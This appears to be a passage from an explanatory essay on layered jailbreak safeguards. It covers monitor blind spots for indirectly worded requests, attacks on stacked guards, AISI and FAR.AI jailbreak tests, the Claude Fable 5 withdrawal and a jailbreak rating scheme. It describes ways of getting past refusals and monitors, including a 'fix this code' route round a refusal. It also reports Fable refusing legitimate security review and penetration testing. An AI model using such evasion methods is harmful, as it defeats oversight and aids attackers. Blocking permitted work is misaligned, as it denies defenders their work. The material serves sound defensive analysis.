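If the layers have different miss rates, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes

p₁p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Sol failed to refuse 41 per cent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, and OpenAI's monitors missed 19.4 per cent of harmful cyber cases. If these failures were independent, about 8 per cent of harmful requests would get past both. With a correlation of 0.3, about 14 per cent would. (The two rates come from different tests, so this is only an illustration.)

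Two layers can fail together even if they share no design flaw, because some requests are hard for both to catch. Suppose that 80 of 100 harmful requests are obvious and 20 are subtle. Each layer catches all the obvious ones and misses half of the subtle ones, with chance alone deciding which. Each layer therefore misses 10% of the requests, and multiplying the two rates would predict that only one request gets past both. The actual number is about five, because all the misses fall among the same 20 subtle requests.

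### Monitors that catch what the model already refuses

A monitor adds no protection when it flags a request the model would have refused anyway. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) therefore measured how well monitors catch the requests a model answers.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and prepared three versions of each. The blunt version named the harmful aim outright, the direct version stated it plainly, and the indirect version only implied it. Two language models checked that all three were requests for the same thing, and people checked a sample. Karne then sent each version eight times to Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, and counted the version as answered if the model complied at least once.

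The monitors included four text classifiers from different developers. Karne set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations.

| Wording | Answered by the model, out of 647 | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by Qwen3Guard | Flagged by WildGuard | Flagged by gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 12 | 94% | 99% | 99% | 76% |
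| Direct | 71 | 77% | 89% | 88% | 74% |
| Indirect | 340 | 15% | 40% | 54% | 59% |

The classifiers did best on blunt requests, which the model almost always refused on its own, and worst on indirect requests, which it answered more than half the time. Llama Guard 3 caught 26 per cent of the indirect requests the model refused but only 4 per cent of those it answered, a ratio of 6.4. The ratio for gpt-oss-safeguard was only 1.1, meaning it caught nearly the same share of both. Three monitors that read the model's internal state had ratios of about 3, so they too caught a smaller share of the requests the model answered.

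The model may have been right to answer softer requests if its replies were also milder, so Karne checked the replies to the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered in a softer version. Two automatic graders compared the replies with the original requests, and for 297 of the 344, both judged at least one reply harmful. The best of the text classifiers missed 153 of the 344, and the worst missed 321.

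Another possibility is that the model answers less serious requests, which monitors are also less likely to flag. Karne divided the requests into eight kinds of harm, and across the four text classifiers combined, the monitors still caught refused requests more often than answered ones in every category. This makes severity a less likely explanation, although requests within a category can still differ in severity.

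### Why adding monitors hardly helped

If a system blocks a request whenever any monitor flags it, each new monitor also adds false alarms. Seven monitors that each wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless requests would together flag almost 7 per cent if their errors were independent. To keep the total at 1 per cent, the developer has to make every monitor less sensitive.

Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors. When each monitor kept its own 1 per cent threshold, the best pair reduced missed requests from 153 to 108, but false alarms rose to 1.8 per cent. The best single monitor missed 116 at that false alarm rate, so most of the improvement came from flagging more requests rather than from adding a monitor. When pairs had to keep false alarms within 1 per cent, none that blocked on either monitor's warning did better than the best single monitor. Averaging the two monitors' scores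 helped in only one case, reducing the misses to 133. All seven monitors together missed 184, more than the best one alone.

In 15 of the 21 pairs, the monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Karne thinks this is because they treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne changed the internal state of one classifier, Qwen3Guard, for indirect requests to resemble its state for blunt ones, without changing the text. Qwen3Guard then flagged all the requests that the model had answered, up from 26 per cent. A change calculated only from blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests raised the rate to 96 per cent. Karne treats these results as supporting evidence rather than proof, because they come from one classifier and one kind of intervention.

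### Retraining a monitor, and the false alarms it causes

A developer can try to retrain a monitor that has learned to associate harm with blunt wording. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. The table shows how often each version caught indirect requests that the model answered, and how often it wrongly flagged two kinds of harmless request. One kind contains alarming words, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process.

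| Retraining data | Harmful indirect requests caught | False alarms, indirect wording | False alarms, alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

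When only harmful requests were worded indirectly, the monitor learned to flag indirect wording itself. Adding harmless examples in the same style removed most of the resulting false alarms. The last version in the table also halved the false alarms caused by alarming words, but it caught only 23 per cent of harmful requests that used persuasion, down from 36 per cent for the version before it.

Karne also tried a more obvious remedy, training the monitor on added harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Many of these were indirect, so the monitor learned to treat indirect wording as safe and lost all its improvement on other tests. A developer who adds such examples to reduce over-refusal could weaken a monitor without noticing, especially if they test it only on blunt requests.

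The study used open models and monitors, and its requests were single messages in English. A second open-weight model, Qwen3 32B, answered even more of the indirect requests, and the best text classifier missed 195 of the 470 requests that Qwen answered only in their softer version. But all these monitors checked only the requests. The classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use also check the replies, which may contain obviously dangerous instructions even when the request was indirect. They may miss fewer of these requests, but Karne's results don't show whether they do.

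### Attacking the whole stack

Nobody in Karne's study was trying to get past the monitors. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, using automated attacks that adapted to each safeguard. The attacks targeted each safeguard separately, then all seven together.

One safeguard provided nearly all the protection. Without any safeguards, the attack got harmful answers to 74 per cent of requests. A separate classifier, called the guard model, reduced this to 3 per cent. All seven safeguards together reduced it to 2 per cent, but that further drop is too small to show that the other six helped.

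Alotaibi and Ahmed then removed the guard model. The remaining six safeguards together let through 57 per cent of requests, compared with 65 per cent for the strongest of the six alone. A developer who had tested the safeguards only one at a time might have expected the combination to let through 47 per cent, because that was the share of requests that got past every one of the six in separate attacks.

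The separate tests also underestimated over-refusal. The model alone refused 8 of 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. With the seven safeguards added one at a time, it refused 60 of the requests in at least one test. With all seven combined, it refused 83, including 23 that it had not refused with any single safeguard. Combining the safeguards caused these new refusals because some of them changed the prompt or the way the model produced its answer.

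On the older but more cautious Llama 2, none of 300 attacks got through all seven safeguards. However, the system also refused all 500 harmless requests that the researchers tried, so it would have been useless in practice.

The safeguards often failed on the same kinds of request, but the results of two separate runs of the attack against the unprotected model overlapped about as much. Alotaibi and Ahmed think most of the overlap occurs because some harmful requests are much easier to get answered than others, as with the obvious and subtle requests above. They could not show that any particular pair of safeguards shared a weakness.

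A second attack, which used a language model to rewrite requests, got past the best layer, the guard model, 19 per cent of the time. The first attack succeeded only 3 per cent of the time, despite trying about 30 times as many versions. These are small, old models, so the exact rates are a poor guide to commercial systems. But a developer who tests a combination of layers against only one kind of attacker could overestimate its protection with a newer model too.

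### Trying to make layers fail differently

OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 to respond safely to biology requests, and trains the classifiers that monitor it separately, so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes. This should help if the shared mistakes come from the same faulty examples. It may help less with requests that are hard for any system to judge. Karne's text classifiers came from four developers and still tended to miss the same requests.

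Layers are more likely to fail independently when they use different information. An account check can detect a payment card that appeared in an earlier attack, however the attacker words the request. In the earlier email example, the hidden instruction deceived the assistant but did not affect the mail program's list of approved recipients. A second classifier that reads the same message as the first is more likely to miss the same attacks.

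### OpenAI and AISI test GPT-5.6

Testing a complete system avoids the need to estimate these correlations. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It then measured how many tasks in CyberGym, a collection of computer security problems, could be completed using the best jailbreak. Each attack had to get past all the safeguards over hundreds of interactions.

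With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 83.6 per cent without a jailbreak. This attack therefore did not noticeably reduce the model's performance, unlike the disguises that lowered Claude Opus 4's scores on science questions. With blocking on, the jailbroken model succeeded 10.0 per cent of the time, and 0 per cent after OpenAI made further fixes.

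If a task took 100 interactions and the monitors had an independent chance of about 2 per cent of blocking each one, the attacker's success rate would fall from 83 to 10 per cent. The reduction would be smaller if the attacker had a disguise that the monitors consistently missed.

The fall to zero applies to one jailbreak that OpenAI already knew about. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. Some allowed the model to complete long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Before releasing the model, OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected to find similar ones with more testing.

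Unlike a criminal, AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and could see how the classifiers labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker may learn only that the system blocked a request, and may lose their account before finding out why. AISI's results are therefore good evidence that weaknesses existed, but they probably underestimate the time an outsider would need to find them.

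### Known techniques against four commercial systems

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tested what someone could do with ordinary access. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in one of these areas.

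| System, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks from random combinations | Universal jailbreaks from expert combinations | Total | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing systems than as actual prices. The counts may also be too low, because the automatic evaluators missed 23.6 per cent of successful jailbreaks in a check against human judgement. If they missed the same share everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on 90 per cent of requests would score only about 69 per cent and would not count as universal.

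Timm and colleagues think the two strongest systems benefited from more than a year of work on layered defence. This is plausible, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both invested heavily in classifiers. However, the models also differ in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the layers.

These results are compatible with AISI's. FAR.AI used a fixed set of mostly public techniques, which developers can prepare for. It deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the system, whereas AISI attacked GPT-5.6 over several rounds with detailed feedback. FAR.AI also asked for written answers, while some of AISI's jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks with tools. GPT-5.6 Sol can resist every combination in FAR.AI's test and still be vulnerable to a new attack that a skilled team designs for it.

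FAR.AI could also have missed some successful combinations of its own techniques. If one combination in 1,000 worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all more than a third of the time. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so in that case about 100,000 working ones would remain undiscovered. The expert's 500 failures make such a miss less likely but do not rule it out. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls its test "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

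The announcement also argues that safety depends on the weakest system an attacker can reach. An attacker has to get past every necessary layer, but only in one company's system, so one who cannot jailbreak Sol can try Grok. Sol's safeguards still matter if the attacker needs something that only Sol can do well. FAR.AI did not check whether the answers it obtained were accurate enough to be useful.

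### What the attacker has to spend

Layers can make an attack take much longer even when they do not prevent it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, Davies reports that the expert time needed to find a jailbreak rose about 40-fold, from 10 minutes to 7 hours, between models released six months apart. Yet AISI eventually found jailbreaks in every system it tested.

A model's capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, so Davies credits the improvement to engineering work rather than greater intelligence. Developers had also concentrated that work on certain dangers. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for some other harmful content. A slow jailbreak on one subject is therefore weak evidence of how well the rest of the system is protected.

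Seven hours may be enough to put off someone acting on impulse, or a fraudster who can write the letter without help. It is unlikely to stop a state's intelligence service. Even a $14,000 search would be a reasonable investment for a criminal gang that expects a ransom of $500,000. A gang that finds a universal jailbreak can also use it against many victims until the developer fixes it, which lowers the cost per victim.

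Delay is more valuable when the provider is watching. Suppose that each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success and a separate 2 per cent chance of getting the account banned. If the attacker keeps trying until one of these happens, the chance of succeeding first is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.02) ≈ 0.048

or about 5 per cent. Without bans, a patient attacker would eventually succeed. Doubling the chance of a ban would reduce the attacker's chance of success about as much as halving the success rate of each attempt, and the provider could do it without making the model refuse more requests.

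But an attacker who can open or steal 15 accounts would have about a 52 per cent chance of success if the provider did not link the accounts. Detection can also help after the first success, because the provider may be able to close the account before the attacker finishes a long operation, warn the victim, and fix the weakness before someone else finds it.

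## Who decides that the protection is good enough?

Slowing attackers down and detecting them early reduce the damage from a jailbreak, but even the best systems sometimes fail, so someone has to decide how much failure is acceptable. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how much was acceptable for Claude Fable 5. The following month, the model withstood every combination of attacks in FAR.AI's tests.

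### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

On the evening of 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

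Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. According to *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (James, 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had "refused" to fix the problem.

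Officials also complained about the timing of the release, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, which cites the news site Axios. An executive order of 2 June had called for voluntary government review of advanced models, and Anthropic released Fable before the reviewing body existed. One official also accused the company of knowing that a jailbreak could occur. This criticism is weak because every developer knows that, and Anthropic had said so when it released the model.

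The evidence came from Amazon researchers. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon first told Anthropic what it had found. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to officials, though reportedly about advanced models in general.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, appears to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report. thezvi's blog post *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes her account of it. The researchers gave Fable some public code with known flaws and some new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes.

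Kahn (2026) reports that Moussouris found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. In Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, she denies that there was a jailbreak. The two accounts differ partly over what counts as a jailbreak. Fable helped with something its safeguards had just blocked, which fits the usual definition, but fixing faulty code is also one of the main reasons people use such a model.

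Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models could do the same work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the other models were publicly available, so outsiders could check it.

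More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's argument. They added that the order took a good tool away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, asked whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had influenced the decision. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had called the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

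Outside support for the government's concern came mainly from Amazon. The blogger thezvi argued that the government needs the power to take a model offline in an emergency, but that this case did not justify using that power.

Three days after the release, the government knew that researchers had found one way around the safeguards, and it could not be sure that nobody would find a worse one. That uncertainty is a better argument for the order than the jailbreak itself. It could justify a pause of a few days while experts compared Fable with other models, but it is harder to see why the comparison should have taken more than two weeks.

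### How access returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic says Fable returned on 1 July, while NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls* gives the day as Thursday, which was 2 July. The difference may be due to time zones, since NDTV Profit is Indian.

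In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time (99.9 per cent, according to CyberScoop). Adding a classifier was probably much quicker than retraining Fable, but the new one also flagged more harmless requests for programming help. Anthropic therefore made Fable less useful to honest programmers in order to block something it had described as routine defensive work.

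Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's own testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is reporting CAISI's view accurately, Fable was already well protected when the government ordered the restrictions.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that the US government has no set process for approving such models. Other developers therefore could not learn from this case what requirements their own models would have to meet. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and said it wanted binding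 rules that apply equally to all leading developers.

### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government also had no common scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic proposed one in July. In November the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released a similar draft, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. It covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, the Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises people not to rely on the draft in the meantime.

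The framework scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four factors. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains what the lowest and highest scores mean. The last two columns of the table show the scores for two invented jailbreaks.

| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 | Narrow jailbreak | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Similar to the model without safeguards | 0 | 3 |
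| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 3 | 0 |

The narrow jailbreak gets a model to point out one known flaw in one old accounting program. Anyone can find the method on a forum, but a free scanner finds the same flaw. The universal jailbreak lets a model search for unknown flaws and write malicious software as well as it could without safeguards. A research team spent months and a lot of computing time finding this jailbreak and has told only the developer about it.

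The narrow jailbreak scores a total of 5 and the universal one 8, which makes them look closer than they are. The Forum therefore lets capability gain limit the overall rating. Because the narrow jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, it stays at the bottom of the scale however easy it is to find. Publishing the universal jailbreak would raise its score for ease of discovery from 0 to 3, and its total from 8 to 11, even though the model had not changed. Developers therefore have a good reason to reward people who report jailbreaks privately. Anthropic started a programme for such reports after the Fable dispute.

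Capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic's draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Ratings based on a changing baseline can fall while the danger grows, which is also a weakness of judging open-weight releases by their marginal risk. As open-weight models improve, more people can carry out an attack, but a jailbreak that helps with it gets a lower score. The Forum accepts that a jailbreak with a score of zero can still be harmful.

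Anthropic's draft makes some allowance for the opposite mistake, in which a narrow jailbreak looks less serious than it is. People can raise the calculated rating but not lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak worked only once but revealed an unknown flaw in software that millions of computers use.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak in Amazon's report would score zero for capability gain. But someone would still have had to test the other models first, and the government might not have trusted Anthropic to do it. Even with an agreed score, the decision whether to withdraw Fable would also have depended on how quickly the developer could fix the problem and how much its customers would lose.

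### How developers set their own standards

Developers usually decide for themselves whether a model's protection is good enough before they release it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the common procedure. A company identifies serious risks, decides what level of ability would call for extra safeguards, and tests whether its model has reached that level. If the model has, the company adds safeguards but must still judge how strong they need to be.

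The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels. Before release, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule this group. It also recommends that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable, let outsiders enforce them, and promise to notify the authorities when a model crosses one. Measurable thresholds would help because people can disagree for a long time about what "sufficiently" means, especially when a product launch depends on the answer.

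A safety case makes such judgements easier to examine. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. A safety case for GPT-5.6 might claim that a criminal could not use it to complete a serious cyberattack. The developer could support this by arguing that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, that monitors interrupt long attacks, and that investigators close accounts before much damage occurs. A critic could then point out that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. The case would then depend more on the monitors and investigators, and the developer would need better evidence for both.

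Anthropic had a different stated aim for Fable, which was that any jailbreak should either be narrow or take very large resources to find. It relied on monitoring to detect and stop successful attacks quickly. The company argued that this made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already in use. This aim is more realistic than promising that nobody will ever jailbreak the model. However, Anthropic did not specify in its statement how large the resources should be or how quickly it should stop attacks, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has met its aim.

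Better measurements would not settle the question completely. In simple terms, it makes sense to block a kind of request if

p × H > (1 − p) × B

where p is the probability that the person asking intends harm, H is the damage that answering a harmful request would do, and B is the benefit that an honest user would lose. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, blocking all of them is worthwhile only if H is more than 999 times B. Tests can help to estimate p, but people have to decide how to compare a hospital's stolen records with thousands of programmers' lost hours. The developer loses revenue when it blocks honest customers, while a hospital that may never have used the model suffers most of the harm from an attack. This is a strong argument against leaving the decision to the developer alone.

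Outsiders have begun to write standards too. FAR.AI has published a deliberately modest minimum for safeguards, but it cannot make companies meet it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, note that new laws increasingly build companies' own frameworks into reporting requirements, which makes it harder for a company to abandon a promise quietly. But a company that promised very little has little to report, so the researchers assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria to see what each one commits its company to do.

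### What the law requires beyond the model

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the code into a sample policy for an imaginary developer. The policy includes security measures, outside assessors, monitoring after release and incident reports, so a high refusal score would satisfy only a small part of it. The code requires each developer to define and justify the level of risk it will accept, and sets no single acceptable jailbreak rate for all of them. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers.

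Data protection law applies to many more organisations, including those that only use AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the available technology and its cost. If the contract that the email assistant forwarded to a stranger had contained employees' names and salaries, the company that connected the assistant to the mailbox would normally have been responsible for protecting that information. A supplier that processed it for the company would also have had security duties.

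The company would have to report the leak to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the employees was high, the company would have to tell them too. The leak alone would not prove that the company broke the law, because the GDPR does not require perfect security. But a company would probably struggle to defend relying only on the model's training when it could have cheaply restricted who received the assistant's messages.

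### What the layers cost users

One drawback of Fable's safeguards is that they keep users from doing some legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, with a larger safety margin than for any previous model. The classifiers also block penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic knows this work is legitimate but says it will keep blocking it until it can better identify who should have access.

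Moussouris complains of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" and argues that a flaw still exists when a model refuses to look for it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that many other practitioners are also frustrated. Anthropic reduces the disruption by telling users when it has blocked a request and sending the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The weaker model is enough for routine debugging, but not for a defender who needs to find a flaw that only Fable would detect.

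Users also give up privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this has hurt its relations with customers. A law firm, for example, may have promised its clients not to leave their documents on another company's servers. Stored conversations can also be stolen. Under the GDPR, an organisation may keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires.

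The identity checks behind trusted access can reduce the amount of blocked work. Techzine reports that Anthropic was preparing to verify users' identities, presumably to comply with the export controls. If it had been able to check nationality on 12 June, Americans could have kept Fable while everyone else lost it. But the checks also require people to hand over sensitive documents, and they exclude some people who have good reasons to remain anonymous, such as a journalist investigating their own government.

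All these measures give providers more power over their customers. A provider can read conversations, decide which professions deserve access, replace one model with another and close an account. Governments can use that power too. The order of 12 June led Anthropic to cut off a model that the company says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A right of appeal and published reasons for each restriction would make mistakes easier to correct. A hospital that cannot risk losing its assistant overnight could run an open-weight model instead.
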